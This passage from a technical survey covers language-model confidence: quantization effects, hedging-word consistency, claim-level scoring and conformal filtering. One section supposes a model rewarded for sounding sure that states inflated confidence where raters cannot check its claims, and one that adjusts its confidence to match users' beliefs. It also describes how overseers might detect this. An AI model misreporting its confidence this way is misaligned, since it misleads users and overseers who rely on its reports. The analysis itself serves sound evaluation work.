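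Yes-or-no questions also fall into two less obvious groups, those the model answers yes and those it answers no. A change that preserves the order of the questions by probability of "yes" can reverse their order by confidence. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 on one question and 0.30 on another. It answers yes to the first with a confidence of 0.80 and no to the second with a confidence of 0.70. If something lowers the probability of "yes" by 0.10 on both questions, the answers stay the same, but the model's confidence is now 0.70 on the first and 0.80 on the second.

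Shifts of this kind occur when developers compress models by storing their weights with less precision. According to *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), compression reduced one small Llama model's share of "yes" answers from 48% to 38% and raised its ECE by 0.037. Correcting for the change in its tendency to say yes turned that increase into a decrease of 0.008. The correction also removed the study's largest ECE increase, 0.154, though the model that showed it could barely distinguish questions whose answer was yes from those whose answer was no to begin with.

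### If a model gains by seeming reliable

A reward for sounding sure would raise the level, but its effect on the order depends on the reward. Suppose training rewards a model for a low Brier score and adds a bonus of *k* times its stated confidence, because raters like assurance. If the model has a chance *p* of being right and states a confidence of *c*, its average reward is

*kc* − *p*(1 − *c*)² − (1 − *p*)*c*²

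The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence *c* equals *p* + *k*/2, where *p* is the chance that the claim is right, or 1 if that sum exceeds 1. With *k* = 0.2, the best strategy is to add 10 percentage points to the confidence stated for each claim, up to 100%. The order survives except at the top, where all claims with at least a 90% chance of being right are tied at 100%. If the reward did not depend on whether claims were right, the best strategy would be to state 100% every time, which would erase the order.

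A bonus that differs between claims is more worrying. Raters can easily check a date but may be unable to check a legal argument, so they might punish false confidence only in the date. With *k* = 0 for dates and *k* = 0.6 for legal arguments, a date with an 80% chance of being right gets a stated confidence of 80%, and a legal argument with a 60% chance gets 90%. The model then sounds most confident where raters are least able to catch its mistakes. Agreeing with the user could also distort the order. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that preference-trained models adjust their confidence to match what a user believes.

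They also point out that ordinary benchmarks reward guessing. Most give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so an answer with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead lost one point, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. This explains why models might answer when they should express doubt, but it doesn't show that they rank their claims wrongly.

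Experiments that rewarded models for accurate confidence had mixed effects on the order. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, standard reinforcement learning improved the Brier score and ECE, but AUROC fell during training. The models tried only a few different confidence values for each question, so they may have had little chance to learn finer distinctions.

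*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports the opposite result for a model with 7 billion parameters that played text-based games. About 6% of the model's steps succeeded, and training lowered its average confidence from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the reward. Much of the improvement in ECE came from learning that success was rare, but AUROC in the early steps of a game also rose by 0.048 to 0.101, so a reward can correct the level and improve the order at the same time.

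Neither experiment rewarded a model for merely appearing reliable or tested whether it would misreport its confidence on purpose. The reward model that Zhou and colleagues examined comes closer to such an incentive, but they tested only how it scored different phrases. An overseer could look for the distortion by having experts grade a sample of claims that ordinary raters can't check. If the model is much more overconfident on those claims than on easily checked ones, a ranking by confidence that mixes the two will put too many of its mistakes on the hard-to-check claims near the top.

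## Whether hedging words keep their order

Readers usually assume that a model is more confident in a claim marked "probably" than in one marked "possibly". That is safe only if the model uses "probably" when its confidence is higher, whatever probabilities it attaches to the two words. When researchers ask models what such words mean, the models rank them sensibly. In the models' own answers, unhedged sentences tend to have higher confidence than hedged ones, but the ranking of the hedges by confidence often changes between tasks.

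### Asking models what the words mean

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The models' averages closely followed a benchmark that combines 20 studies of people. The largest difference was for "possible", which models put at about 51, level with "even chance", while people put it at about 37.

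The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a word that fitted it, and then asked in a separate request what number that word stood for. The second number differed from the first by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Four small models had average errors above 25 points, the error that always answering 50 would give.

This tests vocabulary, because the models had no answers of their own to hedge. A model could pass it and still use hedges without regard to its confidence when it answers a real question.

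### Giving each hedge a value

To study the hedges that models use in their answers, Liu and Cohan prompted 13 models to answer briefly and hedge precisely, with at most one hedge per sentence. Another model then identified any hedge in each sentence and merged variants of the same phrase. Sentences without a hedge formed their own category.

A model's confidence in a sentence was estimated by sampling twenty more answers to the same question and having a judge model compare each one with the sentence. An answer counts as 1 if it supports the sentence, 0.5 if it is unclear and 0 if it contradicts the sentence. If 14 answers support the sentence, two are unclear and four contradict it, the confidence is 15/20, or 0.75. A hedge's value is the average confidence of the sentences that contain it, calculated separately for each task.

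These are the values of six hedges for Qwen3-32B on four of the eleven datasets. PopQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions, MMLU exam questions and SciQ science questions:

| Hedge | PopQA | SimpleQA | MMLU | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| presumably | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| apparently | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
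| might | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

To compare two datasets, Liu and Cohan rank the hedges that the model used at least ten times in each and calculate Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, the formula is

*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of hedges and *d* is the difference between a hedge's places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. In the table, PopQA and MMLU put the six hedges in the same order, so their correlation is 1. On SimpleQA, "might" moves from fifth place to first and "apparently" from fourth to second, which pushes three other hedges down two places each. The squared differences add up to 32, and the correlation with PopQA is only 0.09. A model's overall rank correlation is an average over all pairs of datasets.

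Two further measures test the values themselves. For the within-task error, Liu and Cohan calculate each hedge's value from one set of questions and compare it with the model's confidence in new sentences from the same dataset. If "probably" has a value of 0.66 and a new sentence containing it has a confidence of 0.90, the error is 0.24. They average these errors over sentences, then hedges, then datasets. The cross-task error uses the value from one dataset and new sentences from another. For example, the PopQA value of "probably" would be off by at least 0.30 on average for SciQ sentences, whose average confidence is 0.96.

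### Hedged and unhedged sentences

| Model | Within-task error | Cross-task error | Rank correlation | Rank correlation without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
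| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Only two of the 13 models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.3 70B, kept their order of hedging words when Liu and Cohan removed the unhedged category from the rankings. The rank correlation fell for the other 11, and the median dropped from 0.77 to 0.39. With the unhedged category counted as one more hedge, 11 of the 13 models had a correlation of at least 0.68.

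A category that ranks first on every task can make the rankings look consistent even when the other categories have no consistent order. Suppose a model uses four hedges, and their orders on two tasks have a correlation of 0. Adding unhedged sentences at the top of both rankings raises the correlation to 0.50.

This effect may not account for the whole drop. With six hedges, it could raise a plain average from 0.27 to 0.54, but Qwen3-32B's correlation was 0.88. Liu and Cohan transform the correlations before averaging them, which gives extra weight to values near 1 or −1 and may explain some of the difference. The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the change than for its size.

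The rounded values for the six hedges in the Qwen3-32B table give an average correlation of about 0.66 over all 55 pairs of datasets, which is also higher than the published 0.27. "Probably" is above "possibly" on all eleven datasets. The published figure includes hedges that only some of the datasets share, and those may be less stable. For this model at least, a reader can be fairly confident about the order of "probably" and "possibly" within one task, but not about the order of "apparently" and "might".

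The results across the 13 models support treating hedging as a signal with two levels, hedged and unhedged, much more strongly than as a scale with a separate step for each word. However, Liu and Cohan found that the hedge values of larger models often formed several clusters, so some models may have a few usable levels. The two-level signal also has exceptions. On SciQ, GPT-5's sentences with "most likely" had an average confidence of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for its unhedged sentences.

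Some of the disorder may come from what counts as a hedge. In one GPT-5 answer, the extraction step picked out "often" from the claim that colder oceans are often more hostile to algae. "Often" describes frequency and doesn't show how confident the model is in the claim. Another possible reason is that some hedge values are nearly equal. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lay so close together that small changes could easily reorder them.

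Confidence varies widely among sentences that use the same hedging word. On PopQA, Qwen3-32B's average confidence for "probably" and "possibly" differed by 0.16, but the standard deviation within each group was 0.16 to 0.18. If confidence in both groups followed a bell curve, a random "probably" sentence would have higher confidence than a random "possibly" sentence about 75% of the time. For "probably" and "likely", the figure would be 55%, so a reader learns almost nothing from the choice between them.

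Liu and Cohan repeated the test on four models with a prompt that described the model as having excellent awareness of its own confidence. The prompt did not help much. The rank correlations changed little, and the hedge values moved closer together in all four models.

### The same hedge on an easier task

Readers can't compare hedges across tasks, even if the order is stable within each task. Qwen3-32B's "possibly" had a value of 0.86 on SciQ, above the 0.66 of its "probably" on PopQA. Ranking both sets of answers together by their hedges would therefore go wrong in the same way as in the earlier example of history and chemistry questions.

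Hedge values vary partly with task difficulty. For eight of the 13 models, the correlation between a hedge's value on a dataset and the model's accuracy on that dataset was at least 0.60. Cross-task error was higher than within-task error for every model, and more than twice as high for GPT-5. An overseer with answers from several tasks therefore needs a separate table of hedge values for each task.

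### Tying hedges to accuracy

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, scored each hedge by the share of answers containing it that were right. If a model uses "fairly certain" in 31 answers and 20 are right, the score is 0.645. They tested seven models on seven sets of questions, including law, medicine and mathematics. The average rank correlation of hedges between question sets was only 0.21, and the highest for any model was 0.37, for Qwen2.5-32B.

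Ranking hedges by how accurate the hedged answers are can give a different order from ranking them by how consistently the model repeats those answers across samples. When a model repeats a popular misconception in every sample, this raises the accompanying hedge's score for agreement but lowers its score for accuracy.

This may explain less of the gap between the two studies than it seems to. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, and its rank correlation was 0.11 by accuracy and 0.46 by sampling agreement. But without the unhedged sentences, the correlation by sampling agreement was only 0.18. The accuracy study also had a category for answers without a hedge, but it prompted models to express confidence in every answer, so that category probably had less influence.

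Chance is another possible explanation, since accuracy is a noisy measure for rare hedges. When a hedge appears only ten times, its measured accuracy is uncertain by about 23 percentage points, which is more than many hedges differ from each other. However, the average correlation was still 0.21 when Liu and colleagues kept only hedges with at least 100 uses, so rare hedges can't be the main cause.

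Even within one subject, a change in difficulty disturbed the order of hedging words. The rank correlation between an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems was 0.38 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.26 for Mistral 7B.

The two studies' results also differ on whether better models use hedges more consistently. In the accuracy study, models that answered more questions correctly tended to keep hedges in a more stable order, with a correlation of 0.75 across the seven models. Liu and Cohan's results show no such pattern when unhedged sentences are excluded. Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.78, while the much larger Qwen3-32B scored 0.27.

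Hedges were more useful when the questions stayed similar. Using each hedge's past accuracy as its confidence gave an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.08 on new questions from the same set, compared with 0.17 for percentages the models stated. On a different set, the ECE for hedges rose to 0.18. The comparison is unfair to the stated percentages, because only the hedges were calibrated with graded answers. It still suggests that a developer with a few thousand graded answers to one kind of question could turn a model's hedges into reasonable probabilities.

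### Reading hedges as people would

Ordinary users have no table of hedge values, so they have to read hedges as normal English. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested how well that works by collecting human confidence ratings, from 0 to 100, for thousands of hedged sentences and training a small model to predict the rating of a new sentence. The predictions were typically off by about 7 points from the average human rating, calculated without the most unusual responses, but individual readers can differ widely over the same phrase.

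They then used the predicted ratings as confidence scores for models' answers to SimpleQA questions. With an ordinary prompt, the AUROC was 0.50 for GPT-5 and 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the prompt told the models to hedge if they were uncertain, the AUROC rose to 0.82 for Claude but only 0.53 for GPT-5.

This result is more hopeful than the low rank correlations, but compatible with them. A model that hedged 80% of its wrong answers and 16% of its right ones would have an AUROC of 0.82 even if it chose its hedging words at random. Tao and colleagues also counted refusals to answer as zero confidence, so part of the AUROC may come from the model declining questions it could not answer. Their test shows that the wording as a whole can separate right answers from wrong ones within one set of questions, but not that each hedge has a fixed place in an order.

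In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the human and model meanings of hedges phrase by phrase. They took the human meanings from psychological studies, which they combined into a table of 115 phrases with an average of 336 ratings each. For the models, they fitted a value to each phrase from graded answers. If the hedges in an answer have an average value of *c*, the penalty is −log *c* when the answer is right and −log(1 − *c*) when it is wrong. The fitting procedure minimizes the total penalty. For a hedge that always appears alone, the best value would be the share of its answers that are right. A further penalty keeps the values of similar phrases close together, which helps with rare phrases.

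These are some of the results for GPT-4o on SciQ:

| Phrase | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 1.000 | 0.920 |
| I think | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| almost certain | 0.677 | 0.920 |
| very likely | 0.355 | 0.853 |
| likely | 0.000 | 0.655 |

The values in the GPT-4o column are hard to accept as probabilities. A value of 0 for "likely" would mean that answers containing it were never right. All the published GPT-4o values are also multiples of 1/31 and range from exactly 0 to 1, which suggests that the fitted numbers were later rescaled. Their order is more informative. GPT-4o's "I think" ranks above its "almost certain" and "very likely", while people rank it well below both. Liu and Cohan's study found a similar reversal for Qwen3-32B on the same dataset. "Reasonably certain" had a value of 0.89 and "likely" had 0.96, although people give "reasonably certain" the higher probability.

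Such reversals can mislead a reader who relies on ordinary English. When Duan and colleagues used the human values to score GPT-4o's answers to school mathematics problems, the AUROC was 0.41, so wording that sounds more certain to people accompanied wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Using the fitted values raised the AUROC to about 0.60. For answers with a single hedge, only a change in the order of the hedges could raise it, but when an answer contains several hedges, the spacing between their values also matters.

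On the vocabulary test of Petridis and colleagues, GPT-4o's numbers were off by only 7 points on average. This doesn't conflict with the reversals on SciQ, because the vocabulary test measures how well the model interprets a word, while the SciQ results measure how often answers containing that word are right. GPT-4o can give a sensible number for "likely" and still use the word in answers that are less reliable than those with "I think".

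Different models seem to share some of these habits. When Duan and colleagues fitted the values on one model's SciQ answers and applied them to another's, the AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.72. A developer without graded answers from a new model might therefore start with an older model's values, but only for the same kind of question.

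## Ranking the claims within one long answer

A chatbot's biography can contain two dozen claims, and a reader with time to check only a few needs to know which are most likely to be wrong. Most of the rankings described so far compare answers to different questions, so a model can do well by giving lower confidence on harder questions. Differences in question difficulty are largely missing within one answer because all the claims share a subject. In the largest direct test, many models ranked the parts of a single answer little better than chance.

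### From one answer to a list of claims

To study this, researchers have to separate the claims, give each a confidence score and find out which are true. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared several scoring methods. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, wrote 500 biographies and 400 texts on other subjects, such as chemical elements and mountains. Gemini 2.5 Flash then split each answer into about 25 claims and checked each one against the subject's Wikipedia article.

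The results depend on whether an answer is split into claims or sentences. In the biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims were right but only 46% of the sentences were, because one wrong claim makes the whole sentence wrong.

According to *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025), most ways of scoring confidence don't apply directly to a claim inside a longer text. One solution is a form of sampling agreement. Bouchard and colleagues drew ten more answers to the same prompt, and a small language model estimated the probability that each one supported the claim. The claim's score is the average over the *m* extra answers:

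confidence = (1/*m*) Σ<sub>j</sub> P(answer *j* supports the claim)

This score had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.79, depending on the model and the subject. A more complex method, which links claims and answers in a network, did about equally well.

Another method turns each claim into a question and asks the model it several times. Its AUROC was only 0.56 to 0.65, partly because many claims are hard to turn into good questions. If the claim is that Katherine Ryan was an actor, the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, so varied replies don't indicate doubt. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this problem but gives the answer away.

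### Where splitting and labelling go wrong

Splitting passages into claims seems to cause few obvious errors. *VetScore* (2026) reports that a manual check of 120 passages from answers to veterinary questions found problems in 11. Five claims had changed slightly in meaning, three passages needed further splitting, two claims contained a word such as "it" with nothing to refer to, and one claim was uninformative. Correcting the splits changed the scores of the affected passages by 0.07 on average, but changed the average score of all 120 passages by only 0.006.

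A claim can also lose context it needs. If an answer says a drug is safe for adults with healthy kidneys, a program might extract the claim that the drug is safe, which is false for other patients. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a conflict between isolating facts and keeping the context that gives them their meaning. Splitting an answer too little can also cause errors. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that graders accepted claims with several parts when the evidence supported only some of the parts. They also accepted outdated evidence.

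*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that splitting claims more finely affected different graders differently, so no level of detail is best for every grader. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved fact-checking when each small claim had its own evidence and a reliable label, but could make no difference or make it worse when the evidence was coarse and the labels were noisy.

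Even random labelling errors make a ranking look worse than it is. Suppose half the claims are right, the true AUROC is 0.80, and the grader reverses a random tenth of the labels. The measured AUROC is then 0.74.

### Why a good overall score may not help the reader

Suppose a model writes two answers with ten claims each. In answer A, every claim has a confidence of 0.9 and nine are right. In answer B, every claim has a confidence of 0.5 and four are right. Pooling the claims gives 13 right and 7 wrong ones, which form 91 pairs:

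| Right claim from | Wrong claim from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 54 | 54 |
| A | A | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| B | B | 24 | 12 (ties) |
| B | A | 4 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 70.5/91, or 0.77. But within each answer all the claims are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. The scores correctly show that B is less reliable than A, but they don't help a reader find the one mistake in A or the four correct claims in B.

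Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, measure ranking both across answers and within a single answer. Their "macro-AUROC" pools the claims from all answers, while their "micro-AUROC" compares only claims from the same answer. Micro-AUROC can't use answers that are entirely right or entirely wrong, because they contain no pairs of right and wrong claims to compare.

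Most published figures are pooled, including the AUROCs from Bouchard and colleagues and those in *IUQ* (2026), which tests another method based on repeated sampling. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns about pooling test sets of different difficulty and instead computes an AUROC for each set and averages them. This removes the effect of differences between test sets, but not of differences between answers in the same set.

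Other results from Bouchard and colleagues suggest that differences between answers contributed to their pooled AUROCs. When they averaged the claim scores in each biography, the best methods' averages correlated with the share of correct claims at 0.60 to 0.74, depending on the model, so the scores were quite informative about which biographies were reliable. On the other subjects, the best correlations (0.37 to 0.62) and the best pooled AUROCs (0.67 to 0.72, compared with 0.73 to 0.80 for biographies) were both lower. This fits the explanation but doesn't show how well the scores ranked claims within a biography.

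### A direct test within answers

Amit and colleagues avoided errors in splitting and labelling by using tasks with exactly one right output. The tasks included multiplying matrices, predicting the output of computer programs, and replacing each letter in a DNA sequence with its complement. A program could check every number, word or letter. The test covered nearly 55,000 of these units and 55 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

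For many models, the within-answer AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.70. Pooled rankings were better for whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, than for single units. Scores computed from token probabilities ranked units better than stated confidence did. Reasoning made the models much more accurate but lowered the pooled AUROC by about 23%.

The strict checking may have made the rankings look worse. The program compared units by position, so if a model skipped one letter of DNA, every later letter moved up a place and usually counted as wrong, even if the model had converted it correctly. The researchers found that a more flexible comparison changed the results on some tasks. It is also unclear how far the findings apply to ordinary prose, where some claims are much more obscure than others.

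Errors also tended to occur together. When 15% of the earlier units in an answer were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. To test whether earlier errors cause later ones, Amit and colleagues changed letters a model had already written in the DNA task, then had it continue. Adding errors made the next letter more likely to be wrong, and correcting errors helped, but by less than half as much. If prose behaves similarly, a reader who finds a mistake early in an answer has reason to check what follows, even where the model expresses high confidence.

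### Attaching confidence to each sentence

In *LoVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained two open models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. The models wrote about subjects from three datasets: WildHallu (subjects that chatbot users had asked about), Bios (people) and PopQA (which includes cities, films and companies as well as people). The researchers used only WildHallu for training. GPT-4o graded the truth of each sentence against web or Wikipedia pages, and its grades had a rank correlation of 0.88 with those of two human annotators on 312 sentences.

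The researchers compared three kinds of training. In supervised training, the model imitated text with correct scores. In preference training, it learned to prefer those scores to random ones for the same sentences. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own text and received a reward that depended on

*f* log *c* + (1 − *f*) log(1 − *c*)

where *f* is the truth of the sentence and *c* is the stated confidence, both from 0 to 1. For a false sentence, this is −0.92 at a confidence of 0.6 and −2.30 at 0.9, so a confident mistake costs much more.

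The table shows Llama's results when it scored a fixed text sentence by sentence. LUQ is a method based on agreement between samples. ECE here is a version for truth grades between 0 and 1.

| Method | Rank correlation: WildHallu / Bios / PopQA | ECE: WildHallu / Bios / PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, asked for a score | 0.13 / 0.11 / 0.18 | 0.22 / 0.25 / 0.22 |
| LUQ | 0.57 / 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.22 / 0.30 / 0.23 |
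| Supervised training | 0.51 / 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.15 / 0.26 / 0.26 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.57 / 0.65 / 0.63 | 0.03 / 0.04 / 0.06 |
| Preference training | 0.60 / 0.66 / 0.63 | 0.05 / 0.07 / 0.02 |

All three kinds of training ordered the claims much better than asking the model for a score. Compared with LUQ, they greatly improved the level of the scores, but the ranking was about the same or slightly better. The trained model was also about 20 times as fast as LUQ because it needed no extra samples. Averaging LUQ's scores with those from preference training raised the rank correlation by about another 0.05, which suggests that the two sets of scores contain partly different information.

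These correlations pool sentences from many answers, so the scores might mainly separate well-known subjects from obscure ones. One experiment suggests this. When Zhang and colleagues hid the scores the model had given to earlier sentences, the rank correlation on WildHallu fell from 0.57 to 0.43 for the model trained with reinforcement learning and from 0.60 to 0.52 for the one given preference training. The models may have used the earlier scores to judge how reliable the whole answer was. But they had learned to score sentences with the earlier scores visible, so the unfamiliar format may also have made them less accurate.

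### Listing claims before writing the answer

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a method called CURE, in which the model assesses its claims before it writes the answer. The model first reasons about the question and notes its doubts, then lists separate claims, each with a confidence from 0 to 1. It writes the final answer only from claims above a chosen threshold and prints the confidence next to each one.

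Training first teaches the model this format and rewards relevant claims that someone could check. The next stage trains the model on preferences between pairs of lists that contain the same claims with different confidence, so it learns only about the confidence. The last stage rewards true claims without adjusting the text that expresses confidence. Each true claim adds 0.4 points and each false one subtracts 0.6, which discourages the model from including claims that are probably false.

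Liu and Wang tested Llama 3.1 8B on biographies and on two sets of open-ended questions, FactBench and LongFact. They compared CURE with token confidence from the original model and with LitCab, which adjusts the model's token probabilities:

| Method | AUROC: FactBench | AUROC: LongFact | AUROC: Biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.541 | 0.591 | 0.691 |
| LitCab | 0.575 | 0.601 | 0.693 |
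| CURE | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.676 |

CURE improved the ranking on two of the three sets. It also produced more accurate claims than L2RF, a method that trains only for factual accuracy. On biographies, 65.9% of CURE's claims were right, compared with 47.1% of L2RF's.

The AUROCs are hard to compare because each method scored a different set of claims. CURE changes what the model writes, and if a model omits its most doubtful claims, the remaining ones are harder to rank. The figures are also pooled across answers, so CURE's advantage on FactBench doesn't show that it makes errors easier for readers to find within a single answer.

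Liu and Wang also tried rewarding accuracy and calibration at the same time. As the model's claims became more accurate, it learned to give nearly all of them high confidence, with about 95% of its scores above 0.9. The best AUROC from this approach on FactBench was 0.621.

### Better numbers for each claim

Converting claim scores into calibrated probabilities may not improve their order. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on TriviaQA and on TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions. GPT-4o mini split each answer into claims of at most 15 words. A claim's confidence was

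*α* × (share of sampled answers containing the claim) + (1 − *α*) × (verification score)

The researchers took the verification score from stated confidence or token probabilities and chose the weight *α* separately for each model. They then used labelled answers to rescale the results.

For GPT-4o on TriviaQA, this method had an ECE of 0.006, compared with 0.096 for rescaled token confidence in the whole answer. But its AUROC was lower, at 0.623 compared with 0.765. Rescaling alone preserves the order of the confidence scores, so it left Llama 3.1 8B's AURC on TriviaQA unchanged at 0.523.

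On TruthfulQA, the claim method's AUROC was below 0.5 for all five models with a reported result, and as low as 0.151 for Qwen2.5 7B. Abbasli and colleagues attribute this to models confidently accepting false premises, but their other figures don't fit that explanation well. The method's AURC on this set was between 0.001 and 0.005. A random ranking has an expected AURC equal to the error rate, and a ranking worse than chance should usually have a higher one, so the grader must have marked almost every answer as right. The high ECEs would then mean that confidence was too low, and the AUROCs would depend on very few errors.

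The test also provides little evidence about long answers, because each TriviaQA answer is a single fact and several of the baselines score a whole answer at once.

### Removing doubtful claims

A developer can use claim scores to delete doubtful claims before anyone reads the answer. Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, which raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 original claims, the filter removed about 23 of the 28 wrong ones, but also about 27 of the 72 right ones.

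A method called conformal factuality sets the threshold so that a chosen share of filtered answers, such as 90%, contains no wrong claims. It starts with a set of labelled answers. Suppose one answer has claims scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and those at 0.80 and 0.60 are wrong. Keeping only claims above 0.80 removes both errors, so this answer needs a threshold of 0.80, which also removes the correct claim at 0.70.

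With 19 labelled answers and a target of 90%, the developer sorts the 19 thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the 18th. If a new answer comes from the same source as the labelled ones, the threshold it needs is equally likely to take any of 20 places among them. The chance that this threshold is no higher than the 18th is therefore at least 18/20, or 90%. For *n* labelled answers and an allowed failure rate of *α*, the developer uses the threshold in place (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

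Changing all the scores in a way that preserves their order makes no difference here, because the threshold moves with them. But the same threshold applies to every answer, so it still matters whether one answer's scores are higher overall than another's. A threshold of 0.7 keeps all of answer A above, including its mistake, and deletes all of answer B, including four correct claims. A threshold of 0.9 removes A's mistake, but it also deletes every other claim in both answers.

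An empty answer counts as a success under the guarantee because it contains no wrong claims. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore also measured how many answers kept at least one claim, what share of the true claims survived, and whether the remaining text contained enough to answer the question. Their tests covered biographies, mathematics problems and search-engine questions. The models received reference texts containing the information they needed, as in systems that retrieve documents before answering. Then either another model scored the claims, or a small program did so by checking whether a text supported them.

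At high targets, the filter removed much of the useful content with every scoring method. Larger scoring models weren't reliably better, and the small text-checking program matched or beat them on biographies. This suggests that when a good source is available, checking a claim against it can replace a model's own confidence estimate.

The guarantee also failed when the labelled answers differed from the new ones. With a threshold based on claims written by GPT-4, the share of fully correct answers from other models often fell below the target, especially in mathematics. In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with false ones that a model rated as ones it might have written, and the share of fully correct answers fell sharply. Adding enough similar false claims to the labelled set restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty. The replacements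 were deliberately hard to detect, so ordinary errors might have less effect. Still, a developer can't assume that a threshold will keep working when the model or type of question changes.

### Making doubtful claims less specific

Deleting a claim also discards the part the model may have got right. If a model is unsure that Amelia Earhart was born on July 24, 1897, it could still give just the month and year. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) presents a method for doing this. The model splits its answer into claims and states its confidence in each. For every claim below a threshold, it writes increasingly general versions, scores them, and keeps the most specific one above the threshold. If none passes, it deletes the claim. It then combines the remaining claims into a new text.

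To compare this with deletion, the researchers needed to measure how much information a claim contains. They used the share of possible subjects that it rules out, on a logarithmic scale:

information = 1 − log(number of subjects that fit the claim) / log(number of all subjects)

Wikidata, the database they used, listed 12,352,844 people, including 20,313 born in London and 135,340 born in England. "Born in London" therefore has a value of 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. Replacing the first claim with the second instead of deleting it keeps about 70% of its information.

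The tests used five models, including GPT-5.2, on biographies and on open-ended questions from LongFact. Coverage was the share of information kept, and risk was the share of remaining claims without support in Wikipedia. Compared with deleting claims, replacing them with versions from a series of more general ones reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact. For GPT-5.2's biographies, AURC fell from 0.116 to 0.075. Compared with a simpler method, in which the model freely rewrote each doubtful claim, the average improvements were 7% on biographies and 8% on LongFact, though the series did very slightly worse on one model's biographies.

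Stated confidence worked better than token probabilities in these tests, whereas Amit and colleagues found the reverse. As with multiple-choice questions, the reason may be that a number in a matrix has only one possible wording.

Goren and colleagues also offer a way to set the threshold from labelled answers for a chosen error rate, such as 10% of claims. This is weaker than conformal factuality's guarantee, because an answer can meet the target and still contain a mistake. On average, the actual error rates were close to the targets. The method still depends on the model being less confident in its wrong claims than its right ones, since it leaves a false claim unchanged if the model's confidence is above the threshold.

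## Using a ranking to decide what to accept or check

A program can also use confidence scores to decide what to do with a whole answer. It accepts answers that score above a threshold and withholds the rest, or sends them to a person or a stronger model. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) traces this practice, called selective prediction, to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on classifiers with a "reject option", which lets them decline to classify an input.

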